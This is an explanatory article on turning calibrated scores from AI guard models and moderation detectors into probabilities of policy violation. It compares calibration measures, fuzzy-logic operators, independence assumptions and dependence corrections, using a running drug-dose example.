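# Turning calibrated detector scores into probabilities of rule violation

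## Rules, detectors and calibrated scores

Companies that offer language models to the public usually run other programs to check users' prompts and the models' responses. Many of these programs are guard models, which are language models trained to classify a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. Others look for only one thing, such as a threat or a drug dose. We call all of these "detectors", meaning models or programs that read an input or output and return a score between 0 and 1 for one condition.

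A company's rules often involve more than one condition. For example, "A reply that gives a drug dose must refer the reader to a professional" involves two. If a separate detector scores each condition, someone has to combine the two scores into the probability that the reply breaks the rule. Whether it is right to multiply the scores or take the smaller one depends on what the scores mean and how the two conditions are statistically related.

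### From a written rule to a formula

The first step is plain logic. A component condition is a single yes/no statement, such as "the reply gives a drug dose". The dose rule has the form "if there is a dose, there must be a referral", and a rule of that form fails in exactly one way:

violation = dose AND no referral

A reply that doesn't give a dose cannot break the rule. A violation formula is an expression that is true exactly when a reply breaks the rule. In the running example, one detector returns 0.7 for "gives a dose" and another returns 0.6 for "no referral".

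Other rules are lists of forbidden things, and there a single true condition is enough:

violation = hate OR threats OR encouragement of self-harm

A rule that joins its conditions with OR can be rewritten using AND and NOT. A reply obeys the list rule when it contains no hate AND no threats AND no encouragement of self-harm, so any method that handles AND and NOT also handles OR.

Real policies contain both. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban a long list of uses, from threats and harassment to promoting self-harm. One entry, structured like the dose rule, bans tools that give people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". On the detector side, OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free classification service, lists 13 categories. The service returns a score for each category and one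 overall flag.

In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety policy as yes/no predicates and logical rules, and had a language model score each predicate for a given prompt and response. One rule fires when the prompt concerns weapons AND the response gives steps. Eight such rules, joined by OR, define unsafe compliance. A response counts as safe if it is NOT unsafe compliance AND NOT a needless refusal.

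Translating a request into predicates can leave out relevant facts. In one case from Chatterji and colleagues, a user wanted another person's official record, and the model scored "harmful request" at 0.060 because no predicate covered third-party records or the user's authorization. The logic then worked correctly on the wrong facts. The test set labels that prompt unsafe, though Chatterji and colleagues think the final answer, which pointed to the proper government office, was arguably fine. Going from 4 predicates to 16 cut unsafe compliance from 2.0% to 0.5%, and going to 24 didn't reduce it further. The test had 200 unsafe prompts, so that is a drop from four failures to one, which is weak evidence for any particular level of detail.

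The terms in a rule also need definitions. For example, someone must decide whether "take the amount on the label" counts as giving a dose. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, makes the same point about weather forecasts, where someone must first decide how much rain still counts as no rain. A violation probability is always the probability that the formula is true, however well or badly the formula fits the written rule.

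### What a calibrated score is

A guard model produces text, so a score has to come from somewhere inside it. The usual method, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe it, takes the model's raw outputs (logits) z for the two possible answer words and rescales them so that they sum to 1:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

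Nothing in the arithmetic makes the result match how often such content is unsafe, even though it looks like a probability. Chatterji and colleagues get their predicate scores in much the same way, from the words "True" and "False", and they warn that the scores are not calibrated. OpenAI describes its category scores as the model's "confidence" and cautions that policies that rely on them may need recalibration as the underlying model changes.

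A detector is calibrated if, for every score s, the condition holds in a fraction s of the cases that receive that score. In an invented example, two detectors read the same 1,000 replies, of which 360 give a dose. Both detectors give any particular score to the same number of replies, but not to the same replies.

| Score for "gives a dose" | Replies with this score | Doses among them, detector A | Doses among them, detector B | Gap for B |
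|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 90 (45%) | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 110 (55%) | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 0.30 |

Detector A is calibrated, but detector B is not, because a score of 0.7 from B corresponds to a 55% probability of a dose. Under Höltgen's broader definition, predictions are calibrated for a set of cases when their sum equals the number of events that occur. B meets this definition on the full set of a thousand replies, where its scores add up to 360 and there are 360 doses, and fails only on groups within that set. Calibration is always relative to some set of cases. This will matter for the dose rule, where the relevant set is the replies that received a particular pair of scores.

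Subtracting a calibrated score from 1 gives a calibrated score for the opposite condition. If a detector for "contains a referral" is calibrated, 60% of the replies it scores 0.4 contain no referral, so 0.6 is a calibrated score for "no referral". There is no similarly simple way to combine two detectors' scores into a calibrated score for an AND or OR of their conditions.

### Measuring the error

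Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed frequency, with each group weighted by its share of the cases. For detector B it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group, here 0.30. Real scores take thousands of different values, so evaluators usually sort them into bins before measuring the gaps. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used bins of equal width in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

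ECE is an average, so it can be low even when the few high scores that somebody will act on have large errors. This can happen where most traffic is harmless, because most scores are then near 0, where the gaps are small. The direction of the error also matters. B's worst gap produces false alarms, while its gap at score 0.1 lets doses through, since twice as many of those replies contain a dose as the score implies. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) introduced a one-sided measure for this reason in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, a paper on autonomous vehicles and similar machines. The measure counts only errors that overstate the chance that a safety assumption holds.

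Published ECE figures can also hide errors that cancel out. Guo and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, compute ECE from the model's confidence in whichever answer it picked, so a score of 0.1 for "dose" becomes a confidence of 0.9 in "no dose". Suppose 100 replies score 0.1 and none of them gives a dose, while another 100 score 0.9 and 80 of them do. The detector is right in 180 of the 200 cases, which matches its confidence of 0.9, although each score is off by 0.1 as a probability of the condition. Combining conditions requires the error for each condition itself, which is how Ruchkin and colleagues define calibration error.

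Even with that caveat, guard models appear poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and several models gave most of their answers with confidence above 90%. On prompts written to break through safeguards, WildGuard classified very well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. Newer models have improved somewhat. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an average ECE of 8.75% for their LLaDA-Guard, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was the best of the models they compared at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones. Good ranking is enough for a single detector with a threshold, but arithmetic on the scores also requires good calibration.

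A detector can have low calibration error and still fail to separate violations from harmless replies. If it returns 0.36, the base rate in the invented thousand, for every reply, its ECE is zero because 36% of the replies do give a dose. Yet it gives a poem about autumn the same score as an insulin schedule. Such a detector can even have a lower measured error than one that reports the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A predictor that always returns 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. One that reports every true probability exactly has an ECE of at least 1/3 if the scores aren't binned, because each score occurs only once and its observed frequency is therefore 0 or 1.

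The Brier score catches the useless detector. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not; lower is better. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, always predicting a base rate q gives q(1−q) in a large sample, here 0.230. Detector A gets 0.144 and detector B 0.222, barely better than the constant. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the standard way to split the score:

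Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is q(1−q) and depends only on the cases. Resolution measures how much the observed frequency varies from one score to the next, and reliability is the average squared calibration gap. For B, uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability is 0.230 − 0.027 + 0.019, so B's main problem is that its scores barely separate doses from the rest. The constant detector's reliability and resolution terms are both zero.

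So a detector can be perfectly calibrated even if its score carries almost no information about the particular reply. Two detectors can also give the same reply different scores and both be calibrated. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) makes the general point that calibration depends on the information a predictor retains. A violation probability is likewise conditional on stated information about the case.

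### Repairing a score

Platt scaling corrects a detector's scores without changing the detector. Given the detector's logit z, the corrected score is σ(az + b), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constants a and b come from a logistic regression on labelled cases that the detector did not train on. In *Classifier Calibration*, Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio (2021) ran some 24,000 simulated configurations and found that no correction method was best overall, though Platt scaling performed steadily throughout. They also note that calibration is useful because raw scores from different classifiers, such as 3.5 and 17.4, can be on different scales and so can't sensibly be combined.

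Temperature scaling is a version of Platt scaling with only one constant, a temperature T that divides the logit and is again chosen on held-out cases. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, so overconfident scores move towards 0.5. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that accuracy stays the same, since no score crosses 0.5. Because a score of 0.5 also stays at 0.5, temperature scaling cannot correct a detector when only 20% of the cases it scores at 0.5 are violations. Platt's extra constant b can correct this.

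Neither method adds information. Replacing each of B's scores with the frequency in the table would lower its Brier score from 0.222 to 0.203, still well above A's 0.144. Both methods are also fitted to a particular sample. Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used for fitting and the cases met later come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails when new kinds of attack appear.

### Composing is not pooling

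Suppose both scores in the dose example are calibrated. We could do two different things with a 0.7 and a 0.6, and people easily confuse them because both use the same pair of numbers.

Suppose two guard models both score "gives a dose", one at 0.7 and the other at 0.6. Merging these two estimates of the same probability is pooling. The pooled figure might reasonably be 0.65, or it might be higher than 0.7 if the models picked up on separate evidence. If the 0.7 is instead for "gives a dose" and the 0.6 is for "no referral", the scores estimate the probabilities of different facts and have to be composed according to the violation formula. If that formula requires both conditions, the result cannot be 0.65, because every reply that meets both also lacks a referral, and the probability of "no referral" is only 0.6.

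Ruchkin and colleagues distinguish their work in this way from the older literature on combining forecasts, in which all the forecasters address the same event. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) sorts the common formulas by what their inputs mean, and separates reports about one claim from probabilities of separate events. A system may well need both operations, for instance when it pools three dose detectors and then composes the result with a referral detector. Averaging all four scores would be a mistake because the referral detector addresses a different event.

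### What the two scores leave open

If 100 replies all score 0.7 for "gives a dose" and 0.6 for "no referral", and both scores are right for this group, then 70 replies give a dose and 60 lack a referral. The model may tend to leave out the referral when it gives a dose, so that all 60 replies without a referral are among the 70 and 60 replies break the rule. Or it may tend to include a referral when it gives a dose, so that all 30 replies without a dose also lack a referral, which leaves only 30 violations. Both detectors are perfectly calibrated in either case, and any number of violations from 30 to 60 is possible.

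Sometimes the definitions of two conditions are enough to relate the probability that both hold to their individual probabilities. OpenAI defines its category "violence/graphic" as violence depicted in graphic detail, so all content in that category is also violence, and the probability of both is the probability of "violence/graphic". "Gives a dose" and "no referral" have no such link. Their scores of 0.7 and 0.6 do not determine the probability that both conditions hold, and calibrating each detector better would not change that. Determining it also requires a measurement of how often the two conditions occur together, or an assumption about it.

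## Fuzzy truth values read as probabilities

Someone who puts the two scores through a fixed formula can easily make that assumption without noticing. The best-known formulas come from fuzzy logic, which gives vague statements such as "Petr is young" a degree of truth from 0 (totally false) to 1 (totally true). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, the field grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 theory of sets with partial membership. Mainstream fuzzy logics are truth-functional, which means that the values of the parts alone determine the value of the whole. This is convenient when the only information available is two scores, such as 0.7 and 0.6.

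### Three ANDs and their ORs

A fuzzy AND must give the same result whatever the order or grouping of its inputs, never fall when an input rises, and return b when its inputs are 1 and b. Three standard functions meet these conditions: the minimum, the product, and the Łukasiewicz function. Each has a matching OR, because OR can be written using AND and NOT, where NOT a has the value 1 − a.

| Operator | a AND b | For 0.7 and 0.6 | a OR b | For 0.7 and 0.6 | Exact probability when |
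|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(a, b) | 0.6 | max(a, b) | 0.7 | every case of the rarer condition is also a case of the other |
| Product | ab | 0.42 | a + b − ab | 0.88 | the conditions are independent |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.3 | min(1, a + b) | 1 | the conditions overlap as little as possible |

The minimum and the Łukasiewicz AND give the two extremes counted earlier, 60 and 30 violations in 100 replies. The product gives 42, which is the right count if referrals are missing equally often with and without a dose, so that 60% of the 70 replies that give a dose break the rule. Tammet and colleagues match the three ORs to the same patterns. At least one condition is met in 70 replies if the two conditions overlap as much as possible, 88 if they are independent, and all 100 if they overlap as little as possible.

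Choosing an operator means assuming a pattern of dependence between the conditions, and that pattern may be odd. The minimum is right at every pair of scores only if the less likely condition never holds without the other. Among replies that score 0.7 for a dose and 0.6 for no referral, every reply without a referral must give a dose. Among replies that score 0.3 and 0.8, the relation reverses, and every reply with a dose must lack a referral. The Łukasiewicz AND has a different problem, which appears with three conditions. If each has probability 0.5, the operator returns 0 for every pair, which would mean that no two of them ever hold together. That is impossible, because two conditions that each hold half the time and never coincide already cover all the cases, so the third must overlap with at least one of them.

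Many other fuzzy ANDs exist, and some match no dependence pattern. *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2013) states that a fuzzy AND is also a copula (a function that describes one consistent pattern of dependence) exactly when raising an input never raises the output by a larger amount. This condition is necessary because if ten more of 100 replies contain a dose, at most ten more can be violations. The Hamacher product, ab/(a + b − ab), meets the condition and gives 0.48 for the dose example. Its matching OR gives 0.79, so the two total 1.27. The probabilities of AND and OR must total 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, as they do in each row of the table, because adding the probabilities of the two conditions counts their overlap twice. The Hamacher AND and OR therefore correspond to different dependence patterns, and a system that used both would be inconsistent.

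### Why no operator on scores alone is always right

Suppose a calibrated detector gives "contains a referral" a score of 0.5. Then "no referral" also has probability 0.5. The probability of "referral AND referral" is 0.5, and the probability of "referral AND no referral" is 0. A fuzzy AND operator receives 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so it returns the same number for both, and at least one result is wrong. The minimum returns 0.5, which is correct only for the first case, the Łukasiewicz AND returns 0, which is correct only for the second, and the product returns 0.25, which is correct for neither.

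*The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994) is a journal debate in which the computer scientist Charles Elkan criticized fuzzy logic and some of its main figures replied. Elkan, who had published an earlier version in 1993, stated that no single function of two values gives the right value for their AND under every kind of uncertainty. Two other contributors, de Silva and Attikiouzel, gave the example of a plane crash after which nobody knows whether John Doe survived, so "alive" and "dead" each get 0.5. Using the minimum as the value of the AND makes it half true that he is both alive and dead.

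Nobody would write a rule that requires a referral and forbids it. But the proof doesn't depend on contradictions, because the dose rule's own scores fit both of those extremes and no operator can return both. The only safe cases are those where one of the probabilities is exactly 0 or 1. Moreover, a contradiction can enter a formula when someone rewrites it. A reply obeys the dose rule if it is NOT the case that it gives a dose AND has no referral. Equivalently, a reply obeys if it has a referral, OR it has neither a dose nor a referral. Every reply gets the same verdict under both wordings, but the operators can give them different values:

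| Operator | Violation as "dose AND no referral" | Violation as "NOT (referral OR (no dose AND no referral))" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The longer wording mentions the referral twice, and the operators ignore the connection between the two mentions. The product's OR, for instance, treats two alternatives as independent even though they can never both be true. The minimum avoids the discrepancy here only by chance. With 0.2 for a dose and 0.4 for a referral, it gives 0.2 under the short wording and 0.4 under the long one. Elkan proved a theorem about this pair of wordings. If the minimum, the maximum and 1 − a must give both wordings the same value for all statements, at most two different truth values are possible, instead of a full scale from 0 to 1.

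Using other operators doesn't solve the problem. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* generalizes the result to any measure of belief that computes the value of a compound from the values of its parts. Such a measure can express very little at best, and at worst it reduces to plain true and false. In *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, Dubois and Prade (1994) also relaxed the requirement slightly and found that the resulting calculus still lacked expressiveness.

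### Degree of truth and uncertainty

Fuzzy logicians replied, with good reason, that Elkan had misread what the numbers mean. Dubois, Prade and Smets wrote that no author in their field had seriously proposed keeping every equivalence of classical logic. They gave the example of a man 1.75 metres tall. We know his height exactly, yet he is neither completely tall nor completely not tall. If "tall" is true of him to degree 0.5, so is "not tall", and it is acceptable for "tall and not tall" to get 0.5 as well.

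Rudeness works the same way. A curt reply may be rude to degree 0.6 even when nothing about it is unknown, because it is only somewhat rude. By contrast, once someone has defined "gives a drug dose", a reply either gives a dose or doesn't, and a score of 0.7 expresses uncertainty about which. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) make the same distinction in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, where fuzzy logic deals with statements that can be more or less true, and a probability is a degree of belief in a statement that is simply true or false. They reject the description of fuzzy logic as a "poor man's probability theory".

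A calibrated score is by definition a probability rather than a fuzzy truth value. To check calibration, an evaluator counts how often the condition holds, which requires a yes or no for each case. Calibrating a rudeness detector therefore requires first defining rudeness as a yes/no condition, such as "a majority of raters would call this reply rude". The score then estimates the probability that this condition holds, so a mildly but unmistakably rude reply could score close to 1.

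Elkan replied to the fuzzy logicians that a degree of truth can itself be a probability. The degree to which 1.80 metres is tall, for example, could be the probability that people would label someone of that height as tall. This reading is natural for detectors, since many moderation labels come from raters, but it doesn't justify the fuzzy operators, such as taking the minimum for "and". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "voting semantics", in which the truth value of a statement is the share of voters who accept it. Without further restrictions, these shares behave as probabilities, so the share who accept both of two statements isn't fixed by the share who accept each. The minimum rule holds if every voter has a fixed level of scepticism that applies to all statements, because everyone who accepts the less popular statement then also accepts the more popular one. For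 real raters to meet this condition, they would have to differ only in strictness, and never in what they find rude or threatening.

One exchange in the debate concerned the difference between composing and pooling. Elkan defined a watermelon as something red inside and green outside, and supposed a melon for which the evidence of red has strength 0.5 and the evidence of green 0.8. The minimum gives 0.5, but he argued that the answer should be higher because the two signs reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets pointed out that no probability model would give more than 0.5 either, because every melon that meets both conditions is red inside. They are right if the numbers are the final probabilities of the two conditions. If seeing a green rind makes a red interior more likely, the 0.5 should already include that evidence before the two numbers are composed.

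Fuzzy logic and probability can be used together without confusing the two. Hájek and colleagues take the vague statement "it is probable that the reply gives a dose" and set its degree of truth equal to the probability that the reply gives a dose, here 0.7. Fuzzy operators can then combine such statements. If the probability of a missing referral is 0.6, "a dose is probable AND a missing referral is probable" has the value 0.6 under the minimum and 0.3 under the Łukasiewicz AND. "It is probable that the reply gives a dose and lacks a referral" is a separate statement, and the system must get its value from elsewhere because the logic cannot derive it from 0.7 and 0.6. Hájek and colleagues prove that the assignments that satisfy their axioms are exactly the probability functions, so their logic can reason correctly about a violation probability that is supplied to it.

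### Where fuzzy values still serve

Fuzzy logic's great practical success was in controllers, including the automatic transmission of the 1994 Honda Accord. Elkan thought these worked because they had few rules, didn't feed one conclusion into another, and used numbers that engineers tuned until the machine behaved well. He searched databases covering more than 1.3 million papers and found no deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. Dubois, Prade and Smets named five systems in reply, but Elkan answered that the papers about them described prototypes, development tools and clinical trials. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, later called the distinction between controllers and expert systems unfounded, but still thought that fuzzy logicians should give a positive argument for modelling uncertainty their way.

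A moderation team can use the operators as those engineers did. It can compute min(dose, no referral) for each reply, compare the results with labelled violations, and choose the threshold that works best. The minimum doesn't need to be a probability for this, but the team shouldn't then report 0.6 as a 60% chance of a violation.

Ranking cases for human review is a similar use. The minimum requires especially little of the scores here, since the logic based on it depends only on their order. Applying the same increasing function to both detectors' scores therefore leaves the order of the review queue unchanged. The minimum and the product can still produce different orders. A reply with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 ranks below one with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 under the minimum (0.4 against 0.5), but above it under the product (0.36 against 0.30). Only labelled violations can show which order is more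 useful.

Degrees of truth are the right kind of number for measuring severity. If a reply is rude to degree 0.8 and condescending to degree 0.5, taking the minimum, 0.5, is a sensible convention for how badly it breaks a rule against being both. No count of cases could show that convention to be wrong. Mixing degrees of truth with probabilities in one formula is a problem, because the minimum of a 0.7 probability that a reply contains a dose and a 0.5 degree of rudeness is neither a probability nor a severity.

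### Violation in Probabilistic Soft Logic

Probabilistic Soft Logic, a system for reasoning with large sets of rules that may conflict, has its own measure of how far a case violates a rule. Kreinovich and Baral (2017), in *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic*, explain it in terms of probabilities. If a implies b, then b holds whenever a does, so p(b) must be at least as large as p(a). Any shortfall is the violation of "if a then b":

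violation = max(0, p(a) − p(b))

For the dose rule, a is "gives a dose" at 0.7 and b is "contains a referral" at 0.4, so the measure is 0.3. This equals the Łukasiewicz AND of "dose" and "no referral", because 0.7 + (1 − 0.4) − 1 is the same as 0.7 − 0.4. It is therefore the lowest value that P(a and not b) can have. The highest is the smaller of p(a) and 1 − p(b), and the gap can be wide:

| p(dose) | p(referral) | Soft-logic violation | Possible P(dose and no referral) |
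|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |

A measure of zero means only that the two probabilities are compatible with no violations. In the middle row the measure is zero, but every reply that gives a dose could still lack a referral, if all the referrals are in replies that didn't need one.

The system's designers chose the Łukasiewicz AND to keep the computation manageable, not because they had observed that conditions rarely coincide. The system searches for the values that minimize the total weighted violation, and this search is efficient when the function is convex, meaning that its value at an average of two points never exceeds the average of its values there. Kreinovich and Baral prove that the Łukasiewicz AND is the only convex function that stays within the limits probability allows. The proof is short for two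 conditions. For inputs of 0 or 1, any AND equals 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The point (0.7, 0.6) is a weighted average of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Convexity therefore caps the AND at 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.3. Probability allows no value below 0.3, so the AND must equal 0.3. The same steps work for any pair whose sum exceeds 1, and for all other pairs convexity forces the value to 0.

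The values the system computes are not observed frequencies either. In an example from Kreinovich and Baral, people tend to vote as their friends do, and a voter has one friend who backed the incumbent and another who backed the challenger. Let v be the voter's probability of backing the incumbent, and suppose the first friendship has weight 2 and the other weight 1. The total violation is 2(1 − v) + v, which is smallest at v = 1. Some versions of the system square each violation before adding them. With the same evidence, the total is then 2(1 − v)² + v², which is smallest at v = 2/3.

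Entering a safety policy as one of the rules causes another problem, because the system adjusts uncertain facts to satisfy the rules as nearly as possible. Given "if there is a dose, there is a referral", it would tend to lower the probability of a dose or raise the probability of a referral, which would hide the violations that the policy exists to catch. A company that wants to measure the shortfall should keep the detectors' scores fixed. If both scores are right for a group of 100 replies, a shortfall of 0.3 guarantees that at least 30 of them violate the policy.

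## Multiplying scores under independence

If "gives a dose" and "no referral" are independent, the violation probability is the product of their scores, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. This method is popular because it requires only the scores and works for any number of conditions. Multiplying the odds of two scores is a different operation, meant for detectors that score the same condition. Two conditions can be independent in one set of cases but dependent in another, so anyone who assumes independence has to specify the set of cases.

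### Independent given the scores

As with calibration, the set that matters is the replies that received the same pair of scores. If both scores are right for this group, the product is correct when

P(dose and no referral | scores) = P(dose | scores) × P(no referral | scores)

Independence across all replies is a different condition. In an invented example, a chatbot writes 100 replies that score 0.7 for giving a dose and 0.6 for omitting a referral, and another 100, mostly small talk, that score 0.1 and 0.9. The last two columns give the violations for two chatbots that match on everything else.

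| Scores | Replies | Doses | No referral | Product predicts | Violations, chatbot X | Violations, chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 100 | 70 | 60 | 42 | 42 | 50 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| All replies | 200 | 80 | 150 | 60 | 51 | 60 |

For chatbot X, multiplying gives the right result in both groups, even though the conditions are dependent across all 200 replies (independence would give 0.4 × 0.75 × 200 = 60 violations, not 51). For chatbot Y, the conditions are exactly independent across all 200 replies, but the product is too low in both groups. It predicts 42 violations in the first, where there are 50. Someone who checked only Y's traffic as a whole would find no correlation and wrongly conclude that multiplying is safe.

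This problem is well known in multi-label classification, where a program assigns several yes/no labels to one item. *On Label Dependence and Loss Minimization in Multi-Label Classification* argues for separating marginal dependence, which holds across all cases, from conditional dependence, which remains once the input is given. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (2018) cites evaluations in which pairs of labels showed marginal dependence more often than conditional dependence, which is mild support for multiplying scores. But conditional dependence is much harder to measure. According to *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* (2015), the naive method takes a separate classifier for every pair of labels, which would mean 78 classifiers for OpenAI's 13 moderation categories.

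These works condition on the input. So does *DPNL* (2026), a system for combining neural networks with logical rules, which assumes independence "for each fixed input". Scores contain less information than the input. Given the full text of a reply and precise definitions, each condition has probability 0 or 1, so the product is trivially correct. But many replies receive the scores 0.7 and 0.6, and among those replies the two conditions may well be correlated. Independence given the text therefore doesn't imply independence given the scores.

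### How far dependence moves the answer

Let A be the event that a reply gives a dose, and B the event that it has no referral. Let X be 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise, and define Y the same way for B. The averages of X and Y are the two probabilities, p and q. XY is 1 only when both events occur, so its average is P(A and B). The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their averages. It therefore equals P(A and B) − pq, which is the amount by which pq falls short of P(A and B).

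The phi coefficient φ, the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Rearranging gives

P(A and B) = pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

In the dose example, the square root is √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.224, so each 0.1 change in φ shifts the violation probability by about 0.022.

| φ between "dose" and "no referral" | P(both), the violation | P(at least one) |
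|---|---|---|
| −0.53 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The table stops at −0.53 and 0.80 because no group with these two probabilities can have a φ outside that range. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), a paper on investment, gives the general limits:

lowest φ = (max(0, p + q − 1) − pq) / √(p(1−p)q(1−q))

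highest φ = (min(p, q) − pq) / √(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Because these limits vary with p and q, a value of φ measured on one group of replies may be impossible for another. A team might measure φ = 0.5 among replies that score 0.7 and 0.6, then apply it to replies that score 0.1 and 0.9. The formula would return 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.135, which is impossible because only 10% of those replies give a dose. The highest possible φ for that group is 0.11. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) uses the same formula and, in such cases, returns the nearest probability that the two inputs allow. This avoids impossible answers but doesn't correct the borrowed φ. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) calls φ "not a particularly useful measure of dependence" for events, because even perfect dependence usually gives a value short of 1 or −1.

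Small correlations matter most when both conditions are rare, as they are in most moderation traffic. If two conditions each have probability 0.01, multiplying them gives a probability of 0.0001 that both hold. With φ at 0.1, the formula gives 0.00109, almost eleven times as much. The probability that at least one holds barely changes, from 0.0199 to 0.0189. So when conditions are rare, wrongly assuming independence causes a much larger relative error for a rule built with AND than for one built with OR.

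Multiplying three or more scores requires mutual independence, which means that the product rule holds for every combination of the conditions, not only for pairs. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and the conditions are "the first coin is heads", "the second coin is heads" and "the coins differ". Every pair has φ = 0, and the product of the three probabilities is 0.125, but the conditions can never all be true together.

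### Which way the product errs

The sign of φ determines the direction of the error for two conditions:

| Formula | Correct probability | Product if A and B are positively dependent |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)) | too low |
| A OR B | p + q − pq − φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)) | too high |
| A AND NOT B | p(1−q) − φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)) | too high |

The AND row is the dangerous one because the system underestimates violations there. If a chatbot is more likely to leave out the referral when it gives a dose, the 42% estimate for the replies in the example is too low.

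For OR, the error produces false alarms. Suppose a reply scores 0.3 for hate and 0.2 for threats, and the rule forbids both. Independence gives a 0.44 probability of violation, but if φ is 0.5, the correct probability is 0.35. Tammet and colleagues measured the cost of this mistake in a simulated betting game at even odds, where a player divides all their money between bets for and against an event according to its estimated probability. The event was that at least one of two attempts at a task succeeded, and the stronger attempt succeeded whenever the weaker one did. The money grew by about 9% a round for a player who knew the right probabilities, but by less than 3% for one who used the independence formula.

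The last row covers rules of the form "if A then B", which are violated when A is true and B is false. For the dose rule, B is "contains a referral", with probability 0.4. If doses and referrals are positively correlated (φ = 0.5), the violation probability is 0.42 − 0.11 = 0.31, so the product, 0.42, is too high. The formula is the same as before with the sign reversed, because a positive correlation with "referral" is a negative correlation with "no referral".

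That sign is likely because a chatbot that follows the dose rule adds a referral when its reply gives a dose, which makes the two positively dependent. Multiplying the scores assumes that, among replies with the same scores, the rule has had no effect on the chatbot's behaviour. The product will therefore tend to overstate violations by a chatbot that has learned the rule, and understate them for one that someone has manipulated into giving doses without the usual warnings. Applying the same correction to both would make one estimate worse.

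### When parts of a rule share a condition

Even if all the conditions are independent, the parts of a rule may not be. Suppose the company also forbids giving doses to children, and a third detector returns 0.5 for "the user is a child". The violation formula is now

violation = (dose AND no referral) OR (dose AND child)

The first part has probability c1 = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the second has c2 = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Treating the two parts as independent gives 0.42 + 0.35 − 0.42 × 0.35 = 0.623. This is too high because both parts need a dose and therefore tend to be true together.

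Tammet and colleagues work through this pattern with three independent premises, of which one argument uses u and v and another uses v and w. Both arguments hold exactly when all three premises are true. The product c1c2 counts the shared premise twice, so dividing by its probability s once gives the right overlap, and the probability that at least one argument holds is

c1 + c2 − c1c2/s

Here the shared premise is the dose, with s = 0.7. The overlap is 0.147/0.7 = 0.21, which equals 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5. The violation probability is 0.42 + 0.35 − 0.21 = 0.56.

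The error grows with the number of parts. If the rule also bans doses above the limit on the label, and the score for "above the limit" is 0.5, treating the three parts as independent gives 0.755. This is impossible, because every violation involves a dose and the probability of a dose is only 0.7. The correct probability is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.63.

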